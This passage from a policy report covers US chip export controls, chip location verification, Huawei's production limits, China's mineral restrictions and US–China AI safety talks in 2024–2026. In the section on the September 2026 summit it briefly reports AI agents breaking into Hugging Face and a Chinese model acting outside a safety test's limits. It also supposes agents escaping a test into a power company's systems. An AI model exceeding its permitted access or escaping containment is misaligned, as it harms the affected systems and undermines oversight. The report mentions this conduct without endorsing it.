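A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 750 kilometres away. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply is less informative because the network may be congested. It would also be hard to use reply times to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait. Satellite signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls, as Transformer's *Chip location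 verification is the new export control battleground* explains, so satellite positioning can't replace this method.

Cost estimates for location verification depend on what the system includes. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", and its preferred system also includes physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET would have an independent body run the servers, because a chip designer has a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong.

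Timing measurements provide little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because those chips are not yet running. CSET thinks the method would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that location features could give attackers a new way into the chips, including those in allied countries. Supporters answer that the timing signal need not expose any data the chip is processing.

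#### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips. The software lets neoclouds show the identity and location of their chips during the bureau's audits. Nvidia also promised to continue its own visits to customers.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* describes Fleet Intelligence as an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers and sends data to an Nvidia cloud service. It has been generally available since May 2026. For Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration.

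Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. That is more than 1 percent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that, according to Epoch AI, the company had shipped by October 2025. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will begin, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not specified a penalty for refusing. For now the requirement is a company policy, which Nvidia could change without asking the US government or any buyer's government.

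#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

The bill is close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. As of 4 December, Congress had not yet released or passed the final defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

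Under the committee's version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose location software, but periodic audits or inventories would also qualify. Rehman objects that the text does not require random or short-notice inspections like those nuclear inspectors carry out, so an operator could have plenty of time to prepare.

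In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

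The same package includes two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access by Chinese companies, which could settle some of the doubts about the legal basis of the November rule. The Match Act would have US officials negotiate with allies over controls on chip-making equipment, then apply them abroad. In May 2026, the Senate passed a separate bill to reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office.

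### Checking what the chips are doing

Visits and timing signals locate chips, and customer checks identify the companies that rent them. None of the methods in use shows whether a model is safe or whether anyone has tested it.

In 2025 the United States authorised the export of 35,000 Blackwell chips to the Gulf. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed on 8-bit numbers, these chips could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old control on model weights, in about 18 days. Location software would return the same results throughout that time whether the chips were training a leading model or answering customers' questions.

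*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume use can be verified after the sale but provide no way to verify it. Researchers hope that hardware could eventually help, for example if a chip kept a signed record of how much computing it did and how many other chips it was working with. Nvidia's current feature confirms only what the hardware is and how its owner has configured it. Avellar's survey of methods that could be ready within about a year lists only document checks for verifying use.

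Even a perfect record of computing would not show whether the resulting model could help someone attack a power grid. A safety condition would need other evidence:

- **Evaluation reports** would describe the tests, the results and the exact version of the model. If the developer wrote them itself, the other side would have to take its word for much of this.
- **On-site evaluators** could run their own tests and confirm that customers are using the same model that the developer submitted for testing.
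- **Logs of large training runs** would show when the developer trained a model, on which chips and with how much computing. They could reveal a model that nobody had declared.

An inspector could also use chip records to compare the computing recorded in the logs with what the registered chips could have done in the same period. A large gap would need an explanation, such as idle machines or an undeclared training run.

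Governments and companies would object strongly to these checks. Training logs can reveal methods that took a developer years to work out, and a report on a model's weaknesses could help people exploit them. A government may also refuse to let foreign officials examine systems that its armed forces or hospitals use. Chatham House warns that Washington's unpredictability already gives friendly states reason to be careful about relying on AI they don't control, and one-sided inspections would add to that concern.

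One partial answer is for evaluators from a third country to report only whether a model passed an agreed test. Another is for a developer to keep its logs private but hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of each one when it is made. If a dispute arose later, inspectors could compare the log with its fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. They would still need the chip records to check that the log was complete.

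Even parties willing to take part in outside testing need their governments' consent. A treaty that relied on outside evaluators would have to prohibit requests like the one from the White House that interrupted testing by Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Penalties and restoring access

Detection deters a buyer only if it has consequences. Cutting off a whole country over a late report would be excessive and would also hurt the seller, so graduated penalties are a more believable threat. A late report might lead to a warning and more frequent reporting. An operator that can't account for some of its chips might get no new licences until inspectors have visited. The seller could reserve suspension of the whole country's access for cases where its government knowingly tolerated diversion.

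Officials should investigate before they punish, because automatic checks are sometimes wrong. If software checked 35,000 chips once a day and gave one false alarm per 100,000 checks, it would produce about 128 false alarms a year (35,000 × 365 ÷ 100,000). If each one stopped deliveries, an honest buyer would have little reason to trust the arrangement.

The agreement needs to set out how a buyer can regain access as clearly as it sets out the penalty. A buyer that expects permanent exclusion gains nothing by admitting a breach or repairing it. If access resumes once the buyer has accounted for the missing chips and passed an inspection, the buyer still has a reason to cooperate. Access could return in stages, as it did for Anthropic's models in June 2026, starting with small deliveries.

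Stopping further chip shipments is fairly easy. After the bureau issued the November rule, Nvidia halted shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. But chips already installed keep working without the seller's permission. The US government can declare their continued use illegal, penalise the operator, or press the host government to shut the data centre down, but that government may refuse.

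A remote off switch would solve that problem for the seller but create a worse one for the buyer, because foreign hospitals and banks would depend on chips that Washington, or a hacker, could disable at any time. Nvidia opposes such switches, and the Chip Security Act would not require them. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause under which the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area.

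Installed chips weaken the seller's threat in the model. If the buyer's outside option is 40 and a cut-off takes away everything it gains from access, it loses 60. If installed chips preserve half of that gain, it loses only 30, and the seller must detect at least two-thirds of broken promises instead of one-third. Installed chips lose value as newer ones appear, so a halt in deliveries hurts more each year. A halt has the most effect on a buyer still building its data centres and the least on one that already has all the chips it wants.

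## How China responds to chip controls

China, the main target of US chip controls, has responded by making more of its own chips, which leaves it better off if negotiations fail. It also restricts mineral exports, which makes a breakdown in relations more harmful to the United States. And it has turned down chips that Washington was willing to sell, which leaves Washington with less to bargain with.

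### Making its own chips

Huawei made about 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's figures are 4.5 million and 5.9 million. These counts understate Nvidia's lead because Huawei's chips are weaker. Huawei's most powerful current model, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic at roughly half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million.

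The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of this year's Ascend chips will use Chinese-made memory of this kind, another 750,000 will use a slower kind that suits only some tasks, and the remaining 510,000 will depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese firms had built up more than 10 million stacks of the foreign memory before the US controls of December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year.

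China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is already visible. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. One smuggler reportedly arranges for Korean memory to be attached to processors too weak for any data centre, because US rules classify the whole package by its processor. Workshops in China then melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processor away. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no quantities, so it is better evidence of a shortage than of how much memory smugglers bring in.

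CXMT, China's main memory maker, is expanding quickly and could go from starting 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's newer chips also do more computing with each gigabyte, 2.7 times as much as Huawei's in 2026 and 9 times as much in 2028. Together, these advantages mean Nvidia produces about 200 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei could with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and about 100 times as much in 2028.

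Chip-making equipment is the other constraint. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doubts that China will make its own before 2030. Until then, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

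The November 2026 rule also affects Chinese companies that have TSMC or Samsung make their chips, because independent packaging firms can no longer certify that those designs fall outside US restrictions. Both manufacturers suspended some shipments while they applied for US licences, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, which cites the Financial Times. The suspension even affected smartphone processors, though an industry source expected Washington to approve those.

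#### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. This estimate is based on purchases by Chinese customers, while the earlier figure of 10 percent comes from customs and production records. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, citing the same ownership database, puts the Chinese share at 11 percent when measured by electrical power. The gap suggests that Chinese companies need about twice as much power as the world average for the same amount of computing. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

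To keep its share of the world's AI computing power, China has to increase its supply as fast as everyone else. Epoch AI calculates from sales since 2024 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Huawei, by comparison, is not quite doubling the number of chips it makes each year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, hardly more than its total this year, which includes chips made with foreign memory. Even if China smuggled in ten times as much memory as it makes, Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output.

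Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, or 14 to 20 times this year's output, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. That is still less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

China's alternatives to a deal therefore seem likely to improve slowly until about 2028 and much faster after that. If the United States wants to trade chips for Chinese safeguards, it will probably get better terms in the next two years than in 2030. This conclusion depends heavily on one research group's forecasts, particularly of how quickly CXMT learns to make good memory.

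#### More efficient algorithms

Chinese developers can also get more out of each chip, but Epoch AI points out that algorithms needing less memory bandwidth would help Nvidia's customers too. If a new method doubled what every chip could do, Huawei's 880,000 H100 equivalents would do the work of 1.76 million and Nvidia's 23 million the work of 46 million, leaving the ratio between them unchanged.

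Once Chinese companies have enough computing power for a particular task, such as running a good customer service system or finding a certain kind of software flaw, they can do it however many chips the Americans have. Chatham House adds that economic success depends on how widely a country uses AI, which often means using small models that don't need the best chips. Withholding chips is therefore better at keeping China behind than at denying it a particular capability.

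### Restricting minerals

In December 2024, after the Biden administration extended its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. It also tightened checks on graphite. Semiconductors, satellites and military equipment all use some of these materials.

China's control over these minerals varies. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite. It mined only 36 percent of the world's antimony, so American buyers have a better chance of finding antimony elsewhere.

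China next restricted rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for motors and weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China imposed controls on seven of them in April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Exporters needed a licence, and as with American chip licences, officials could learn from the applications which foreign companies depended on the metals.

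In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded in October with much broader rare-earth controls.

#### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025 and agreed to a truce. Each side then suspended some of its measures:

| | Suspended | Still in force |
|---|---|---|
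| United States | Restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies; some tariffs | Controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment |
| China | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US; stricter checks on graphite; the rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users; ordinary licensing of minerals; the rare-earth licensing of April 2025 |

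Neither government repealed the measures it suspended. China's minerals ban would return automatically on 27 November 2026 unless Beijing extended the suspension. The threat to restore the ban is more credible because China would not have to act to carry it out.

The truce came under strain shortly before that date. On 16 November the United States announced its new rule on remote access to chips. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. Its commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The rule took effect on 19 November.

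On 24 November China extended its suspension of restrictions on mineral exports, but only until 27 January 2027. The tariff relief and the pause on additional rare-earth controls run until 10 January. By 26 November China had announced no countermeasure to Washington's new plan for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, told VOA that China had merely extended a suspension and kept its system of export controls.

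Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis quoted by NDTV, thinks Beijing attributes the new US restrictions to a split within the administration. Beijing therefore has reason to stay on good terms with Trump, and new rare-earth controls would wreck the truce. In CNA's analysis of the Shenzhen summit, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit suggests that a US law restricting sales of chip-making equipment would be a "pretty big red line" for China. That law, the Match Act, is in the package that congressional leaders want to attach to the defence bill. If it passes, the January deadline gives Beijing an easy way to retaliate.

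#### What the minerals can buy

A countermeasure increases the seller's loss if there is no deal. In the earlier bargaining example, a countermeasure that costs the seller 30 has the same effect as raising the outside option of the buyer, China, from 40 to 70. On an equal split, the seller would have to pay China 15 for the safeguard instead of getting it free. If the countermeasure also cost China 10 in lost sales, the payment would fall to 10.

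A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. Each government suspended restrictions in return for the other doing the same, but none of those measures concerned the safety of AI models. If the United States eases chip controls to secure gallium, it can no longer offer that concession in exchange for AI safeguards.

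China's leverage can also weaken with use. US officials have urged other countries to develop new sources of critical minerals. Each Chinese restriction makes such sources more attractive to investors, much as American chip controls help Huawei find customers.

### Declining to buy

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, so that it could sell to China under earlier US controls. It sold an estimated one million H20s in 2024, according to a Bloomberg article reposted by IEEE ComSoc, an association of communications engineers. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. The administration reversed its decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

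By then Beijing had become less interested. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it.

Trump made a better offer in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 and the US government would take 25 percent. The government collects its share as a tariff, because the chips come from Taiwan and enter the United States for laboratory testing before they go to China. A January 2026 rule set the conditions described earlier, including the testing.

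*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. A US trade official said in July that very few had shipped, and Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September.

An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, with more memory, so ten full allowances would come to about 750,000 H100 equivalents. Beijing was therefore turning down computing power equal to 85 percent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

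Forkast, a news site, instead attributes the lack of sales to the American conditions, which it says made the Chinese market commercially unviable for Nvidia's best hardware. The conditions probably put off some buyers, but Chinese customs blocked the chips, so other buyers must still have wanted them.

#### Why a declined offer has little bargaining value

If China refuses H200s even when the United States asks for no safeguard in return, Beijing must think the chips are worth no more than its alternative. In the earlier model, this means Washington has no leverage, and asking for a safeguard only makes the offer less attractive.

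Chinese companies and their government value the chips differently. ByteDance may want H200s badly, but Beijing also considers the orders Huawei would lose and the risk that Washington will cut off supply again. Negotiators deal with the government, so the companies' enthusiasm helps only if the companies can persuade Beijing to change its position.

The US government's share of the revenue makes this worse, because a buyer will give up only so much for the chips, and the revenue share leaves less room to ask for a safeguard.

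The refusal of H200s might also be a bargaining tactic. China could be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Trump has suggested selling in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If so, Blackwells may have considerable bargaining value and H200s none.

China's reaction to the November rule also suggests that it still values American chips. Beijing lets few H200s into the country, yet it threatened countermeasures when Washington restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting gives Chinese developers access to the best American hardware without installing it in Chinese data centres. The rule allows case-by-case licences for such rentals, so the United States may have more to offer in negotiations with these licences than with H200 sales.

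China would probably want memory and chip-making machines even more, because its shortages of these are the most severe. But supplying them would help China build its own chip industry and leave the United States with less to offer in later negotiations.

### Do chip controls destroy their own leverage?

Many argue that chip controls give China a reason to become self-sufficient, after which the United States has nothing left to bargain with. Chatham House made a related argument in April 2026, focusing on how Chinese developers work around a shortage of hardware. It also mentioned the phone that Huawei released in 2023 despite US controls on 5G technology. It saw such responses as what one should expect from a market.

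Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia's share was 55 percent, down from the 95 percent it claims to have had before the controls. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

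Epoch AI describes a feedback loop that export controls could start. The controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's Ascend chips, where they find faults in the software. Huawei fixes them, and the improved software attracts more developers. Nvidia benefited from the same process for years.

Others think the controls still constrain China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that China's chip shortage will get worse because its demand for computing power is growing exponentially. It calculates that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Continued smuggling also suggests that the controls are working, since buyers wouldn't pay smugglers' prices for chips they could easily replace. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a training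 run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) questions whether the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency. It expects Beijing to restrict American chips, whatever Washington allows, to create demand for Huawei's. China's treatment of the H200 supports this prediction, but it doesn't show that Beijing would have been as determined to become self-sufficient without the earlier controls, from which it learned not to rely on American suppliers.

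The two sides disagree partly because they are talking about different periods. The controls could leave China desperately short of chips in 2027 and also make it much less dependent on foreign chips by 2032. The American Action Forum notes that Western controls during the Cold War delayed adversaries' technological progress but did not stop it. Delay is enough for a government that wants to use the controls to bargain, provided it reaches a deal before China catches up.

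Some measurements would help to settle how much leverage is left:

| Measurement | If the controls still bind | If leverage is running out | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of chips and memory in China compared with elsewhere | The premium grows | The premium shrinks | Memory reportedly about $4,000 a unit in Shenzhen, up from several hundred dollars |
| Computing power of Huawei chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, compared with Nvidia's output | Stays near 1 percent | Rises well above it before 2028 | About 0.5 percent in 2026; 1 percent forecast for 2028 |
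| Chips that leading Chinese developers choose for training | Nvidia's whenever they can get them | Ascend even when Nvidia's are available | DeepSeek went back to Nvidia |
| Time by which Chinese models trail American ones | Grows along with the gap in compute | Shrinks in spite of that gap | Six to eight months in mid-2026 |

The price premium is probably the most useful measure of demand for foreign technology, because it reflects how much extra buyers will pay. But it has to be compared with prices abroad, because memory is scarce everywhere and the price in Shenzhen could have risen without any export controls. The number of smuggled chips is harder to interpret, because a large number could mean either that the controls are easy to evade or that China badly needs the chips.

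None of these figures would show whether controls caused self-sufficiency. Testing that would require seeing what happens to Huawei's orders when American chips become available again. The H200 decision could have provided this test if Chinese companies had been free to choose, but Beijing's customs officers prevented that. Huawei's higher sales in 2026 could therefore reflect years of American controls or China's own import restrictions.

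## Chip controls in the US–China talks on AI safety

American and Chinese officials have discussed the risks of AI at five main meetings since 2024. Neither government is known to have traded a chip control for an AI safeguard at any of them. The talks have produced a written statement on nuclear weapons, an unwritten one on other military uses of AI, a regular dialogue and a plan for an emergency channel. Over the same period, Washington tightened its chip controls, loosened them and tightened them again.

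### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans wanted to compare approaches to AI risk and to complain about Chinese misuse of the technology. The Chinese wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance and objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. US officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology policies. The meeting ended without a joint statement, and no second round took place before President Biden left office.

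When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, they went a little further and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had spent months urging China to say this. Xi also criticised US technology controls, and Biden said he would keep restricting technology that could be used against American security.

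China probably gave up little by agreeing to the nuclear statement, since neither country was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. Any hope in Beijing that the statement would lead to US restraint on chip controls ended about two weeks later, when the Biden administration restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. China responded with its minerals ban.

### Beijing, May 2026

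President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) mainly promoted deals for American workers, farmers and industry. China wanted what both governments now call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". After the summit, the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, but as of July they had announced few details (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

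The leaders also created a Board of Trade to handle "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets the phrase as excluding advanced chips, AI and export controls from the board's discussions.

Washington does not appear to have eased its chip controls in exchange for talks on AI safety, although this case looks more like an exchange than the others do. It eased controls on Nvidia's H200 in January, and China agreed to the talks in May. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the easing as part of a wider de-escalation, in which China suspended controls on rare earths and other minerals. Washington also asked for a quarter of the sale price rather than a safeguard. Beijing let in very few of the chips, so they would have been a strange reward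 for agreeing to talk.

### Washington, September 2026

By September both countries had more reason to worry. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) notes that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of a safety test.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American preparations for the next summit. He told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that the United States was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks". He expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models, and wanted to keep the two countries' AI systems from diverging. Neither government wanted a slowdown. Trump had rejected American developers' calls for one, and China's foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering".

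On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said only that the two sides had discussed AI-related issues.

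Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. China's foreign ministry described the AI outcomes similarly.

The rest of the summit concerned trade and security. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) lists tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, Chinese purchases of American coal, a two-month extension of the trade truce and a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. The Americans also pressed for more rare earths. The reported outcomes do not include chip controls.

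### The incident channel

The channel does not seem to be working yet. In mid-November Bessent was still planning to discuss it with He Lifeng. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore it, but that its scope and operation were unclear. By early December, neither government had announced that it was open.

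Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says two basic questions are unsettled: what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. An incident could be a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash.

Suppose an American developer's agents escape from a test and enter the computers of a Chinese power company. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion is not a deliberate attack. A communication channel between the governments would help only if the American official on duty had heard about the escape from the developer, had permission to tell China, and could reach someone in Beijing who could hold off a response. If the two sides had defined incidents as attacks by criminals or terrorists,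 the official might not think to call.

Even a well-designed communication channel gives each side only the information the other chooses to report. It can prevent misunderstandings, but it does not require anyone to test a model or fix a fault.

### The chip rule before Shenzhen

The rule on remote access to chips came out on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent, who was about to lead the AI talks there, had done the most to get the rule issued.

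He had been pushing for it for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Greer also favoured a tough approach. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees chip policy, preferred a less restrictive one. Trump's wish for good relations with Xi had slowed the decision, as had advisers who doubted that commercial warfare against China was wise.

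Allegations of chip smuggling then strengthened the case for tighter controls. American authorities accuse a Singaporean firm of helping to divert Nvidia chips. Bessent complained publicly that the Commerce Department was taking too long to act, and the department issued the rule he wanted hours before he and Trump left for Asia.

Trump did not fully commit to either camp. He told reporters that one view was to avoid insulting China and the other was to "do what you have to do", and that neither was wrong. CNA cites American press reports that he delayed even tougher limits on chips.

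Beijing protested on 17 November and threatened countermeasures. The next day Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. The talks went ahead on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and continued over an unplanned lunch.

### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent had said earlier in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Neither government has announced an agreement on testing, and the two have given different accounts of what the presidents said about human control.

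Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted by Rediff (2026). The official Chinese readout also promises more cooperation on AI, but it does not mention chips or any specific agreement on military decisions. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Xi saying almost the same thing about AI in Washington two months earlier.

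Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. An automatic air-defence gun that fires at incoming missiles without human approval would violate the first version of the agreement but probably not the second.

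The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the US government had published no account of its own of the talks by 20 November. Four days later, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent had described.

The military understanding is therefore known only from one American official's description. It would cover far more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but both governments put that earlier agreement in writing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

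Bessent discussed chips in the same interview, but as a separate matter. He said the United States had curtailed remote access and that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. He insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

| Meeting | Who met | Agreed on AI | Were chips discussed? | Nearest change in US chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials from both governments | Nothing announced | China objected to US restrictions on its AI industry | Tightened, October 2023 |
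| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Technology controls in general; neither side moved | Tightened, December 2024 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | New talks on AI safety | Not in the reported outcomes | Eased for the H200, January 2026 |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi, after talks between Bessent and He | A dialogue and an incident channel | Not in the reported outcomes | Tightened, November 2026 |
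| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Not in the Chinese readout or Trump's opening remarks | Tightened, November 2026 |

The changes to chip controls that followed the meetings in Lima and Washington tightened them. The leaders could still have made a secret bargain over chips, but it should have left some trace, such as a control that the United States relaxed soon after a meeting without explaining why.

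### Do controls give China a reason to negotiate?

Some analysts think chip controls make China more willing to negotiate. Daniel Remler of CNAS told the Los Angeles Times that the restrictions are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI, and that Chinese officials were sure to bring them up in Shenzhen. Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis thinks Beijing badly needs to stop further controls. On this view, China might accept safeguards in exchange for relief from the controls.

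Xi's hospitality in Shenzhen fits this argument, as does the timing of the agreement Bessent described, which came three days after Washington announced its toughest restriction of the year.

But a restriction gives the other side a reason to make a concession only if the concession might get the restriction lifted. American officials gave no such assurance, and said before Geneva, and again before Shenzhen, that their controls were not up for negotiation. A Chinese negotiator who believed them would have no reason to offer safeguards in return for chips.

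China's concessions also fit poorly with the idea that pressure produces safeguards. China agreed to human control of nuclear weapons before the December 2024 controls, and to an incident channel before the November rule. Xi's words on human control did not change after that rule came out. If pressure were producing safeguards, China should have offered something noticeably better in Shenzhen than in Washington, and only Bessent's unwritten military agreement might qualify.

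Beijing has traded minerals, not AI safeguards, for relief from American restrictions, as in the Busan truce. This is evidence that controls can bring China into negotiations, but not that they can get it to agree to safeguards.

The argument has not had a fair test, because the US government has never told China which safeguards it would accept in exchange for which licences. The case-by-case licences in the November rule would make such an offer possible, but American officials have given no sign that they plan to make one.

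### Do controls poison the talks?

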